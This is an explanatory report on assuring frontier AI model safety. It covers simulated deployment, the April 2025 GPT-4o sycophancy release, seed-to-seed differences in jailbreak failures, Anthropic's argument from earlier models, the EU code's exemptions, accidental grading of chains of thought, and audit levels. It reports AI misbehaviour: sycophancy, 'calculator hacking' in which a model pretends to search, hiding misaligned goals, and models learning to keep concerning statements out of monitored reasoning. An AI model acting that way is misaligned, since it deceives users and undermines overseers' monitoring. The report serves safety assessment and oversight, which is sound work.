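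Even so, simulated deployment did not always give accurate rates. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted how often each of 20 types of misbehaviour would occur. On average, these predictions were no better than assuming that the rates would not change from the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they have since tried to correct.

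Very rare failures are even harder to catch. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one example. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend keeping stress tests for such failures. An assessor should read the two kinds of result differently, because a stress test shows that a failure is possible, while a representative sample helps estimate how often it happens.

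### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's release of an unusually flattering version of GPT-4o shows how these weaknesses can combine. The company began the release on 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day. The updated model also validated people's doubts, encouraged anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

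The company explained what had happened in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had not skipped its usual checks.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic evaluations of abilities and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test, comparing the new and old versions with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
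| Evaluation for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The expert testers came closest to finding the fault, but none of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these subjective impressions against measurements that looked good. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

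OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, even though the company's published principles for model behaviour already discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work had not become part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In functional safety terms, OpenAI had written a requirement without a test to verify it, and an assessor who traced each requirement to a test could have found the gap before release.

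The A/B test had a different weakness. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together tipped the model towards sycophancy. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also used users' ratings and preferences, so the flattery that the reward had encouraged was likely to score well there too. Two favourable results are weaker evidence when the same bias could have produced both, just as two channels of a reactor's shutdown system give less protection when one misunderstanding of the requirements can defeat both.

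OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and promising to block future releases over behavioural problems, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. These changes make the same fault less likely to get through again. However, a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, showed calculator hacking, which the company was not tracking at the time. Williams and colleagues later found that an open-ended search of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release.

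## Whether the same process gives the same behaviour

Before releasing the April 2025 update, OpenAI checked the same model that users later received. But much of the other evidence about a model comes from related models, such as an earlier release, a small trial version or another run of the same recipe. An assessor who relies on that evidence must assume the repeatability premise, that the same process yields products alike in the properties that matter.

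Part of this premise holds automatically for the warehouse truck company, because every truck runs an exact copy of one program and the company can compile the source code again if it loses the file. Copies of a finished model are also exact. But a developer who trains a second model from the same recipe will get different weights, and developers usually change the recipe when they train a successor.

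### Separate runs of one recipe

Training uses random numbers, generated from a single number called the seed, to set the starting weights and the order of the data. A new seed changes both. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether repeating the same recipe with a different seed produces a model with the same weaknesses.

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of pretraining runs. It covers 25 data recipes, each with its own sources and filtering, and has three models per recipe that differ only in their random seed. Each model has 1 billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues made two safety-trained versions of each of the 75 models, changing only the order of the safety training examples, which produced 150 models.

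Each model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 prompts that combine a harmful request with a jailbreak. A classifier decided which of the coherent responses were refusals. The share that were not is the model's failure rate on that prompt, and its failure rates on all the prompts form a profile. The researchers compared profiles using the Pearson correlation. If *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are two models' failure rates on prompt *i*, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are their averages, the correlation is

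*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² · Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²].

The correlation *r* equals 1 when the two sets of rates lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even two identical models would score below 1. To correct for this, the researchers divided *r* by √(*ρ*₁*ρ*₂), where *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ measure how reliably the responses estimate each model's rates. They estimated *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ by comparing each model's odd-numbered responses with its even-numbered ones.

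| What the two models share, besides safety training | Mean correlation | Prompts that defeat one model at least 90% of the time and also do so to the other | Leads of 10 to 20 points between jailbreak techniques that reverse on the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| The same recipe, but a new run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither recipe nor run | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

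In all 25 recipes, the correlation was highest between models from the same pretraining run, lower between models from different runs of the same recipe, and lowest between models from different recipes. A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one model's rates that the other model's rates can account for, is about 97 per cent for the same run, 66 per cent for the same recipe and 61 per cent for different recipes. Knowing that two models share a recipe therefore adds very little to a forecast of which prompts they will fail on.

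A correlation of 0.811 is still fairly high, partly because all the models tend to refuse blunt requests and comply with the strongest jailbreaks. On the 10 per cent of prompts that one model fails on most often, a model from another run of the same recipe fails about 93 per cent as often. Chang and colleagues also used 1,212 of the prompts to estimate how strong each jailbreak technique is in general and how hard each request is to refuse in general. After they subtracted both estimates, the gap between models that share a run and models that share only a recipe grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Models from different runs differ mostly in how they respond to particular combinations of technique and request.

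Those differences are distinctive enough to identify a run. Given a model's profile, the researchers could always find the other model from the same pretraining run among all 75 runs, and 50 random prompts were enough to find it 98 per cent of the time. When they tried to identify the recipe of a run that was new to the method, they succeeded in 24 of 50 cases, compared with about two expected from guessing.

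The classifier misses many refusals. It put the average failure rate at about 53 per cent, which an audit of its decisions lowered to about 28. It could therefore exaggerate how alike two models from the same run are, if it made the same mistakes on their nearly identical responses. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. Models from the same run were still more alike than models that shared only a recipe, with a gap of 0.156, although the small sample makes the 95 per cent interval wide (0.036 to 0.294). Replacing the safety data with another public set barely changed the gap on the one recipe they tried.

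### Repeating a run from the same seed

Chang and colleagues also tried to repeat a run as exactly as they could. They pretrained one of the DataDecide models twice more on their own computers, using the original code, data and seed, and bit-identical starting weights. After safety training, models from different runs in this group of three had a mean correlation of 0.844. For the same recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between models from runs with different seeds and 0.985 between models from the same run. Fixing the seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between those two figures.

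Different hardware and software do not explain the rest, because the two new runs shared both and still reached only 0.851 with each other. In two further runs, the researchers kept either the original's starting weights or its data order and changed the other, and neither made a detectable difference.

The remaining source of variation is the way graphics processors do arithmetic. They add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary between runs. The order matters because a computer rounds every result. With three significant digits, for example, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 changes nothing. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total becomes 1.01. Small differences like this can grow during training, which involves an enormous number of such sums, because each step builds on the one before.

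Assessors of ordinary software expect a developer's configuration management to be able to rebuild any earlier version. For these models, a complete record of the recipe, code and seed was not enough to reproduce which prompts a model fails on, so a developer has to keep the weights. A developer could get identical weights each time by forcing the processors to add numbers in a fixed order, though training would be somewhat slower. Even then, a slightly different recipe might lead to a model with different weaknesses.

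### Failure rates and particular failures

A correlation between profiles does not reflect differences in overall failure rates. If one model fails exactly 10 percentage points more often than another on every prompt, the correlation between their profiles is still 1. Chang and colleagues therefore analysed each model's average failure rate separately and estimated how much of the variation came from each source.

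| Source of variation in the average failure rate | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Order of examples in safety training | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The recipe is a better predictor of how often a model fails than of which prompts defeat it. The order of the safety examples hardly affects which prompts work, but it accounts for about a fifth of the variation in how often they work. The intervals are wide, so the recipe's share of that variation could be much smaller than half.

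This is moderately encouraging for process evidence, since safety integrity levels (SILs) also concern rates. A developer who has measured several runs of a recipe can roughly forecast the next one. But even if the developer knew the recipe's average exactly, a single model would typically differ from it by 3.44 percentage points. That is about as large as the standard deviation of the 25 recipes' averages, which is 3.5 points. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23.4 per cent of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe.

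Three pretraining runs reduce the error in a recipe's average to 1.99 points. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so reducing it to one point would take about twelve runs. Few developers would pay for twelve full runs of a frontier recipe to learn how much the results vary.

For harm that arises by accident in ordinary use, the rate of failure usually matters more than the particular failures. The particular failures matter more with an attacker, who needs only one prompt that works and can reuse it many times. After a new run of the same recipe, the most effective jailbreak technique stayed the same in only 27 per cent of pairs of models, compared with 67 per cent after a change in the order of the safety examples. A developer who has carefully fixed the weaknesses found in one run may therefore have missed the ones that matter most in the next.

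These experiments also bear on the probability of perfection, which Littlewood and Rushby defined by imagining all the programs that one process might have produced. Chang and colleagues built a small collection of this kind, with six models for each recipe, and measured how much the models varied. For most dangerous dispositions, nobody has built such a collection, so an assessor who bases that probability on the training process has to guess how much the result depended on chance.

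### Whether larger models are more alike

Evidence on model size comes mainly from Pythia, a family of open models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Models of the same size scored about equally well on most tests whatever their seed, but they often got different questions right.

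The researchers measured agreement between individual answers with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is how often two models give the same answer and *p*ₑ is how often they would by chance. Agreement peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If four answers are equally popular, a kappa of 0.5 means two models choose the same answer about 63 per cent of the time. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence that two models will behave alike on any particular question. Chang and colleagues found much the same for refusals.

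Two of the 50 runs produced models with unusual accuracy for their size. Both models were among the ten largest, and in both runs the loss had jumped suddenly during training. The process record is useful here because, before anyone tests the model, an assessor can see from the loss curve that a run went differently from the others.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten seeds at each size to study whether the models become more alike as they train. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. For two models with probabilities *p* and *q*, the researchers calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

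KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*s*) log[*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)],

where the sum runs over all tokens *s*. It is zero when the models make identical predictions and grows as they differ. The researchers averaged it over 4,662 positions in English text and over pairs of seeds.

The models became more alike for the first 256 steps, while they were learning how common each word is. They then became less alike until about step 2,000, as they began to use the surrounding text, even though each model's predictions were steadily improving. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, and this happened faster in models of greater size. The smallest models were about as different from each other at the end of training as at the start.

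If this trend continues, frontier models trained from one recipe could be much more alike than the small models in these experiments. But in the jailbreak results, the correlation between separate runs did not rise steadily with model size. For one recipe, Chang and colleagues found that it was 0.784 at 150 million weights, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at 1 billion.

An average over ordinary text may also be weak evidence about dangerous situations. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models agreed well on common words and on words such as "the" and "of", but differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they were less alike at the end of training than at the start. Rare words differ from rare situations, but a model sees few examples of either, which is a reason to expect more variation between runs in unusual situations than on average.

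The models in these studies are all far smaller than frontier models. The largest have less than a two-hundredth as many weights as DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the open models in the insecure code experiments. According to van der Wal and colleagues, another group has trained ten models with 7 billion weights from different seeds but has not released the intermediate versions. Each run took about 15,000 hours on an A100, a processor widely used for training, so all ten would take about 17 years on a single A100.

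Frontier developers also use a great deal of reinforcement learning, which Chang and colleagues left out. The published comparisons cover predictions of text, answers to test questions, measures of gender bias and refusals, but not deception, sabotage of oversight or reward hacking. No measurements yet show whether a second run of a frontier recipe would produce a model like the first in its disposition towards these last three behaviours.

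### Proven in use

A developer more often needs to draw conclusions about a successor than about a second run. Under the "proven in use" procedure in IEC 61508, a supplier can sometimes offer a product's service record in place of evidence that it met the standard's design requirements for systematic faults, according to a help page from Omron, a maker of industrial controls (*Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software…*). For existing software, IEC (2016) covers such claims only for safety functions at SIL 1 and SIL 2.

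The conditions are demanding even at these levels. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, illustrates them with an invented temperature sensor. A hundred sensors have run the same software version for a total of over half a million hours without a dangerous failure. The supplier then sells the sensor to a new customer, with some chips replaced by others that execute every instruction identically. Extreme heat was an emergency in the old plants, after which the operators shut the plant down and the software restarted, but it is routine for a few hours a day in the new plant.

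The replacement chips report more errors in these conditions, sometimes four at once. The software has too little memory to record several such bursts and eventually crashes unless it is restarted regularly. It now fails about every two weeks, although SIL 1 allows about one dangerous failure in ten years. The new use was within the sensor's specification, and an assessor had judged it "sufficiently similar" to the old one, which was all the 2010 edition of the standard required.

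The new plant does not meet Ladkin's condition that inputs must arrive with the same frequencies as in the recorded history. When his conditions are met, a SIL 1 claim needs 300,000 hours without a failure. A system at the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ failures an hour would have only about a 5 per cent chance of running that long without failing. This corresponds to 95 per cent confidence, although Ladkin gives it as 90 per cent. A SIL 2 claim needs ten times as many hours.

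Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, conclude that engineers usually have to treat a component as a different one after a bug fix, so its earlier record does not carry over. Ladkin allows a supplier to keep some of the earlier evidence if analysis shows that the change affects only a separate part of the program. In *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a 2013 discussion on the safety engineers' mailing list, he reported a general feeling that the statistical approach was impractical because it needed so much data.

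A component that worked well in one system can fail in its successor, as happened with the rocket Ariane 5. Its designers reused a navigation unit, including the software, that had worked well on Ariane 4, and they did less testing as a result. Schäbe and Braband describe the decision to reuse it as a qualitative proven-in-use argument. The Ariane 4 engineers had left one variable, related to horizontal motion, unprotected against excessively large values because they believed that physical limits or a wide margin made these impossible. Ariane 5 accelerated sideways much faster than Ariane 4. On its first flight, in June 1996, the value exceeded its limit and both the main and back-up computers crashed.

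The same fault had been in the software throughout Ariane 4's service. It was harmless there because Ariane 4 was less powerful, so the software's good record was weak evidence of how it would behave on a more powerful rocket.

### Anthropic's argument from earlier models

In its April 2026 risk report, Anthropic uses its experience with earlier models to assess whether Claude Mythos Preview has coherent misaligned goals, meaning harmful aims that a model pursues consistently across many situations. Anthropic believes that its earlier frontier models, up to and including Claude Opus 4.6, could not have reliably hidden such goals across a very large volume of use. If any of them had such goals, the company would have expected to see warning signs after release. It saw none, and infers that its development pipeline tends to produce models without such goals, at least when the models broadly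 resemble those already released.

This is weaker than a proven-in-use claim, because the past experience belongs to other models.

| What a proven-in-use claim needs | What Anthropic has |
|---|---|
| The same product, unchanged | A new model, with a larger gain in capability than between earlier releases |
| The same distribution of inputs | A model that people use more autonomously than any earlier one |
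| Detection of every failure | A judgement that earlier models could not reliably hide coherent misaligned goals |
| Enough operation without failure | A large volume of use without the expected warning signs |

Anthropic therefore relies on the development process that its models share. Its argument resembles the truck company's claim that earlier controllers worked well and that it built the new one in the same way. Each model counts as only one case in that argument, however many conversations it has had, and a company has released a limited number of frontier models.

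Anthropic gives the argument less weight for Mythos Preview than it gave similar arguments before, because the capability gap between this model and Opus 4.6 is larger than the gaps between earlier releases. It still regards the argument as some evidence because the aspects of development most relevant to alignment have enough in common. The public version of the report omits some details to protect intellectual property, so an outside reader cannot fully judge how similar those aspects are.

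A jump in capability weakens the inference from earlier models to a new one. A more capable model may have opportunities that earlier models never had, and it may develop dispositions that they could not, for example because they couldn't plan far enough ahead. A flaw in the process may have been harmless only because earlier models were less capable, just as the software flaw that destroyed Ariane 5 had been harmless at Ariane 4's lower horizontal speeds.

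A developer can also learn less from a clean record when a model is more capable, because the model may be better at concealment. Suppose an observer initially puts the chance that a model has a dangerous goal at 10 per cent, and expects a model with such a goal to show warning signs 95 per cent of the time. If no signs appear, the chance falls to about 0.6 per cent. If a model more skilled at concealment would show signs only 30 per cent of the time, the same clean record lowers the chance only to about 7 per cent. Anthropic's argument uses records from models that the company considers poor at concealment. A clean record from a later, more skilled model would add less to the argument for its successors.

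Anthropic names two exceptions. First, someone could deliberately corrupt the training data, which might make a model behave very differently from its predecessor despite an otherwise similar process. Anthropic has defences against this but cannot rule it out. Second, a model could decide that it must not risk discovery, and either do nothing or act only in ways that would go unnoticed for months. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and earlier models, because it would expect to have seen intermediate failures first. Limited studies of recent models' internal workings provide some further reassurance.

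Anthropic found that small changes to its production training did not readily cause coherent misalignment, which is also some evidence that an accidental change between one model and the next would be unlikely to cause it. But this finding also comes from weaker models, so both it and the argument it supports depend on the assumption that what holds for those models also holds for a much more capable one.

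### Similarly safe models in the EU code

European regulators have their own written rules for relying on an earlier model. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a voluntary code, published on 10 July 2025, that companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying obligations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

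The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to the most advanced models, whose providers must manage "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms connected with those models' capabilities. Every such provider has to consider four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. An appendix on "similarly safe or safer models" lets a provider do less work on a risk if it can compare the new model with a suitable reference model.

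To serve as a reference for a given risk, a model must meet three conditions.

- It was on the market before the publication of the chapter, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the provider has sent its report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator.
- The provider knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for a provider's own models.
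- The provider has no other good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then pass a comparison with the reference. After identifying the risks, the provider must not foresee any materially different way the harm could occur. The new model must score no higher on relevant up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible error. The provider may, however, ignore a minor gain in capability that does not materially increase the risk. The provider must also know of no difference in the models' characteristics that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and have no other good reason to think it greater. Where information is uncertain, the provider must allow a wide enough safety margin.

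These characteristics describe the models themselves, including what they can do, how they tend to behave and which tools they can use. A model does not qualify as similarly safe just because it shares a training recipe with another model. A provider could use the shared recipe to argue that the two models probably have similar tendencies, but it would still have to compare the models.

A model that qualifies is exempt from several duties.

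| Usual duty | Exemption |
|---|---|
| Have qualified independent evaluators test the model as part of the full risk assessment | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Give independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, if the model is among the provider's most capable | If the model qualifies on every risk identified |
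| Publish a summary of the model report where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk | If the model qualifies |
| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework where this is necessary | If all the provider's models qualify |

The provider must still identify the risks, evaluate the model itself and monitor it after release. Before putting the model on the market, the provider must also give the AI Office a report justifying the claim that both models meet the conditions. The exemptions therefore mainly reduce outside scrutiny and routine updates.

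The experiments on seeds suggest a problem with reducing outside scrutiny in particular. Two models trained with the same recipe might have equal benchmark scores and no known difference in their characteristics, yet fail on different jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues conclude that a new pretraining run may need its own adversarial testing. Under the code, independent evaluators might have tested only the reference model, leaving the provider's own staff to find the weaknesses specific to the new one. It is uncertain how serious this problem is for frontier models, because the experiments used much smaller ones.

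A provider can use the comparison only for a model that is at most slightly more capable than the reference. In its argument from earlier models, Anthropic draws a conclusion about a significantly more capable model from the record of weaker ones. Opus 4.6 could hardly serve as the reference for Mythos Preview on a risk that grows with capability, such as cyberattacks.

The conditions for older reference models are looser. A model released the day before publication would meet the first condition after one day in use and without a full assessment, while Ladkin's sensor needed 300,000 hours for a claim at the lowest integrity level. The permitted minor gains could also add up. Samwald and colleagues do not state whether a model that used the exemptions can become the reference for the next one. If it can, a series of seemingly minor gains might take a provider far from the last model that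 outsiders tested.

If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it had skipped. The rest of the chapter still applies during that time. A provider who learns that the new model's own risks may be unacceptable must update its report within a reasonable time and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model.

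## Whether the documented process was the one carried out

A provider's report to the AI Office on a similarly safe model can be no more accurate than the provider's knowledge of its own work. The fidelity premise can fail without anyone lying, as it would if the truck company tested version 2.3 of its software but installed version 2.4. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed such a mistake. Both had let the reward in reinforcement learning depend on the text of the model's reasoning, which they had meant to exclude.

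### Why developers keep reasoning out of the reward

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read this text, or have another model read it, for signs of cheating or deception. This check is much less useful if training has taught the model to make its reasoning look good.

Suppose a model has to repair a faulty program and writes in its chain of thought that it will hard-code the expected test result. A grader that can read this gives the attempt a low reward. The model can get a higher reward either by repairing the program properly or by hard-coding the result without mentioning it.

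In a simple form of reinforcement learning, an attempt with reasoning *c* and answer *a* changes the weights *w* by

Δ*w* = η · *R* · ∂ log *P*(*c*, *a*)/∂*w*,

where *R* is the reward, *P*(*c*, *a*) is the probability that the model produces this attempt, and η is the step size. If the grader sees only *a*, two attempts with the same answer earn the same reward however their reasoning reads, so training has no direct reason to prefer the one that conceals more. If the grader also sees *c*, it may have such a reason.

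Even without this problem, Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete and accurate account of how it reasons. It claims only that if a topic is missing from Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning text, the model is probably not doing sophisticated step-by-step thinking about it. In one test of this claim, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model solved the problems just as well, so it was not relying on a hidden code in the wording.

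The rule against grading chains of thought is a good test of whether the documented process was the one carried out, because engineers can check it without predicting how a model will generalise. They can check whether the input to the reward code contained the model's reasoning.

### Anthropic's disclosures

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety group Redwood Research, lists three occasions when Anthropic exposed a model's chain of thought (CoT) to the system that judged it.

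The earliest incident concerned Claude Opus 4. It seems to have happened because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid such exposure, so the fault lay more in an unclear rule than in a departure from one. The next was a technical error in training Claude Opus 4.6 that affected fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples. These were concentrated near the end of training, where they could still plausibly have influenced the model's behaviour.

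In its April 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a much larger error. Reward code had access to chains of thought in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the code included preference models, which are trained to score responses as a person might. The same error had earlier affected the training of two released models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 was therefore affected by both technical errors.

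The finished models gave no clear sign that the reward code had been reading their chains of thought. Anthropic does not know whether this error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In the SHADE-Arena evaluation, a model must complete a secret side task without giving itself away. Among attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0 per cent for earlier models to about 3.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. The exposed reasoning could have contributed to this rise, but so could the model's greater general ability. A comparison with Opus 4.6 does not help to separate these causes, because the error affected both models. Inspecting the reward code's inputs would have revealed the error directly, which nobody could have inferred from the success rate.

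Anthropic also found errors in its monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It does not believe that any of them pose a significant safety risk at the model's level of capability, but says they reflect a standard of rigour that "would be insufficient for more capable future models." An assessor using Anthropic's process as evidence about a later model therefore needs to know what has changed since April 2026.

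### How cheaply someone could have caught the error

Redwood Research argues that once Anthropic noticed the small error in Opus 4.6, it should have changed its process so that it could not happen again. Redwood's researchers guess that many teams were building training tasks in parallel, that any of them could expose the chain of thought by mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking all the tasks.

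They suggest that someone could have read the exact input to the reward code in 100 randomly chosen episodes. If the error affects 8 per cent of episodes, the chance that a sample of 100 contains none of them is

0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00024,

or about one in 4,000. The inspector would also have to know that the chain of thought should not be there, which is not a given at a company that had already been unclear about the rule. And the sample would have to cover all of training. Because the error was confined to three areas, an inspector who looked only at programming tasks could have read thousands of episodes without finding it.

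Sampling is much less likely to catch the smaller error. If the error affects 0.01 per cent of episodes, a sample of 100 has about a 1 per cent chance of including an affected one, and an inspector would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95 per cent chance. For rare errors, Redwood's researchers propose a test that a computer can repeat across a very large number of episodes. Engineers change only the chain of thought in a recorded episode and rerun the reward code. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, the code is probably reading the chain of thought.

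The researchers estimate that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that building a process to catch faulty tasks fairly reliably before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These figures are rough, since the researchers describe their account of events inside Anthropic as wild speculation. But even ten times as much work would have been a small effort for a company training frontier models.

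Redwood Research does not consider the incidents typical of Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic relied little on chains of thought in its risk report and, in Redwood's view, takes more care over the parts of its safety plan that matter more. Redwood is more worried about the future, when developers may hand much of the work to AI systems that are good at passing checks and likely to miss this kind of mistake.

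### OpenAI's scan of past training runs

In the same critique, Redwood's researchers praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chains of thought out of training. They had heard that some of its staff were working hard to ensure this. OpenAI then built a system to automatically detect training that used chains of thought, ran it on past training runs, and found that it had made the same kind of mistake. The language models that graded each attempt had seen the chain of thought during part of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant.

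The discovery came from a search of training records after the models' release, not from anything odd in their behaviour. Neither informed outsiders nor OpenAI itself had known that its graders were breaking the rule, so a developer's good reputation can establish little about whether it followed its documented process.

OpenAI then investigated whether the mistake had done any damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses the two main kinds of evidence. First, access to the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. Second, a measure of how well a monitor can use a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the measure unaffected, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

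The reviewer concludes that this evidence removes about 80 per cent of the extra concern the mistake caused about deploying the models. The evidence makes a large effect unlikely, but both measurements could have missed a small, specific one.

The affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. The reviewer gives a hypothetical example in which the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1 per cent of those attempts, and the grader lowered the score only when it did. That would be 15 attempts in a million (the review mistakenly gives ten times that number). Over a long enough training run, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its reasoning otherwise stayed the same. The reviewer puts the chance that the models learned to suppress concerning statements at roughly 3 per cent.

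Whether so few attempts could have this effect depends on the length of the run, which OpenAI keeps confidential. The reviewer supposes a run of ten trillion tokens in which the reasoning changed the score in 1 per cent of the affected attempts. The model would still have been under pressure to change its reasoning on 1.5 billion tokens, perhaps more than in almost any published experiment on the subject. OpenAI's comparison of graders could not rule out such an effect. Two graders that are not shown the reasoning might give different scores about 3 per cent of the time just because their instructions differ slightly, which would hide a 1 per cent effect.

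OpenAI had more direct evidence from experiments in which it deliberately graded chains of thought. All but one involved more affected samples than any released model, and the measured properties of the reasoning did not change. The reviewer finds this compelling for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but a model's willingness to admit to a bad goal on rare occasions might respond to training at a different speed.

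How convincing the evidence is also depends on how much a reader trusts OpenAI. The reviewer finds the company's account very reasonable if the missing details are favourable, but "absolutely not convincing" to someone who assumes that OpenAI chose its evidence to reassure people. OpenAI added information to its post that answered the reviewer's most important questions, but the reviewer still had to take some statements on trust.

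### Training data left out by accident

At both companies, the reward code received something it should not have, so the evidence was in its inputs. A skipped step is harder to find. Suppose the truck company plans to fine-tune a language model on five data sets, one of which teaches the model to tell drivers when it does not know an answer. An engineer mistypes that set's file name, and training goes ahead with the other four.

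Every example in the training log is correct, so a reviewer who samples the log will find nothing wrong. A reviewer can find the omission in the records only by comparing the data sets listed in the plan with those the training program actually loaded. Testers might also notice that the model bluffs when it should admit ignorance, but they could blame a weak data set instead of a missing one. If the other four data sets happen to teach some of the same lesson, the model may do well enough that nobody investigates. Redwood Research similarly argues that, in general, the pressure on a model to look good can hide training mistakes without removing the harm.

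### AI Assurance Levels

The errors at Anthropic and OpenAI became public because the companies disclosed them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to let outsiders check companies' claims. An AAL describes how much confidence an audit can justify, whereas a safety integrity level sets a target for a product. An auditor could therefore conclude at a high AAL that a company's safeguards are very poor.

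| Level | Length and typical access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model, some internal documents, the company's statements about training | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of training logs and data, full safety documents, staff interviews | Sloppy work; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; selective reporting of results | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
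| AAL-3, high | Years; model weights, training data, detailed logs, any process or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

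An AAL-1 audit barely tests the fidelity premise, because the auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. If they had asked OpenAI early enough whether its graders read chains of thought, staff would presumably have said no and believed it. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on direct evidence. They rerun a sample of the company's evaluations and use a statistical signature to confirm that the company has deployed the model they audited. This check addresses the truck company's problem with versions 2.3 and 2.4. AAL-2 auditors could also have found Anthropic's larger error if their sample had included inputs to the reward code from one of the three affected areas.

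Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought that, with enough investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost between $300,000 and $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the highest levels several million dollars a year.

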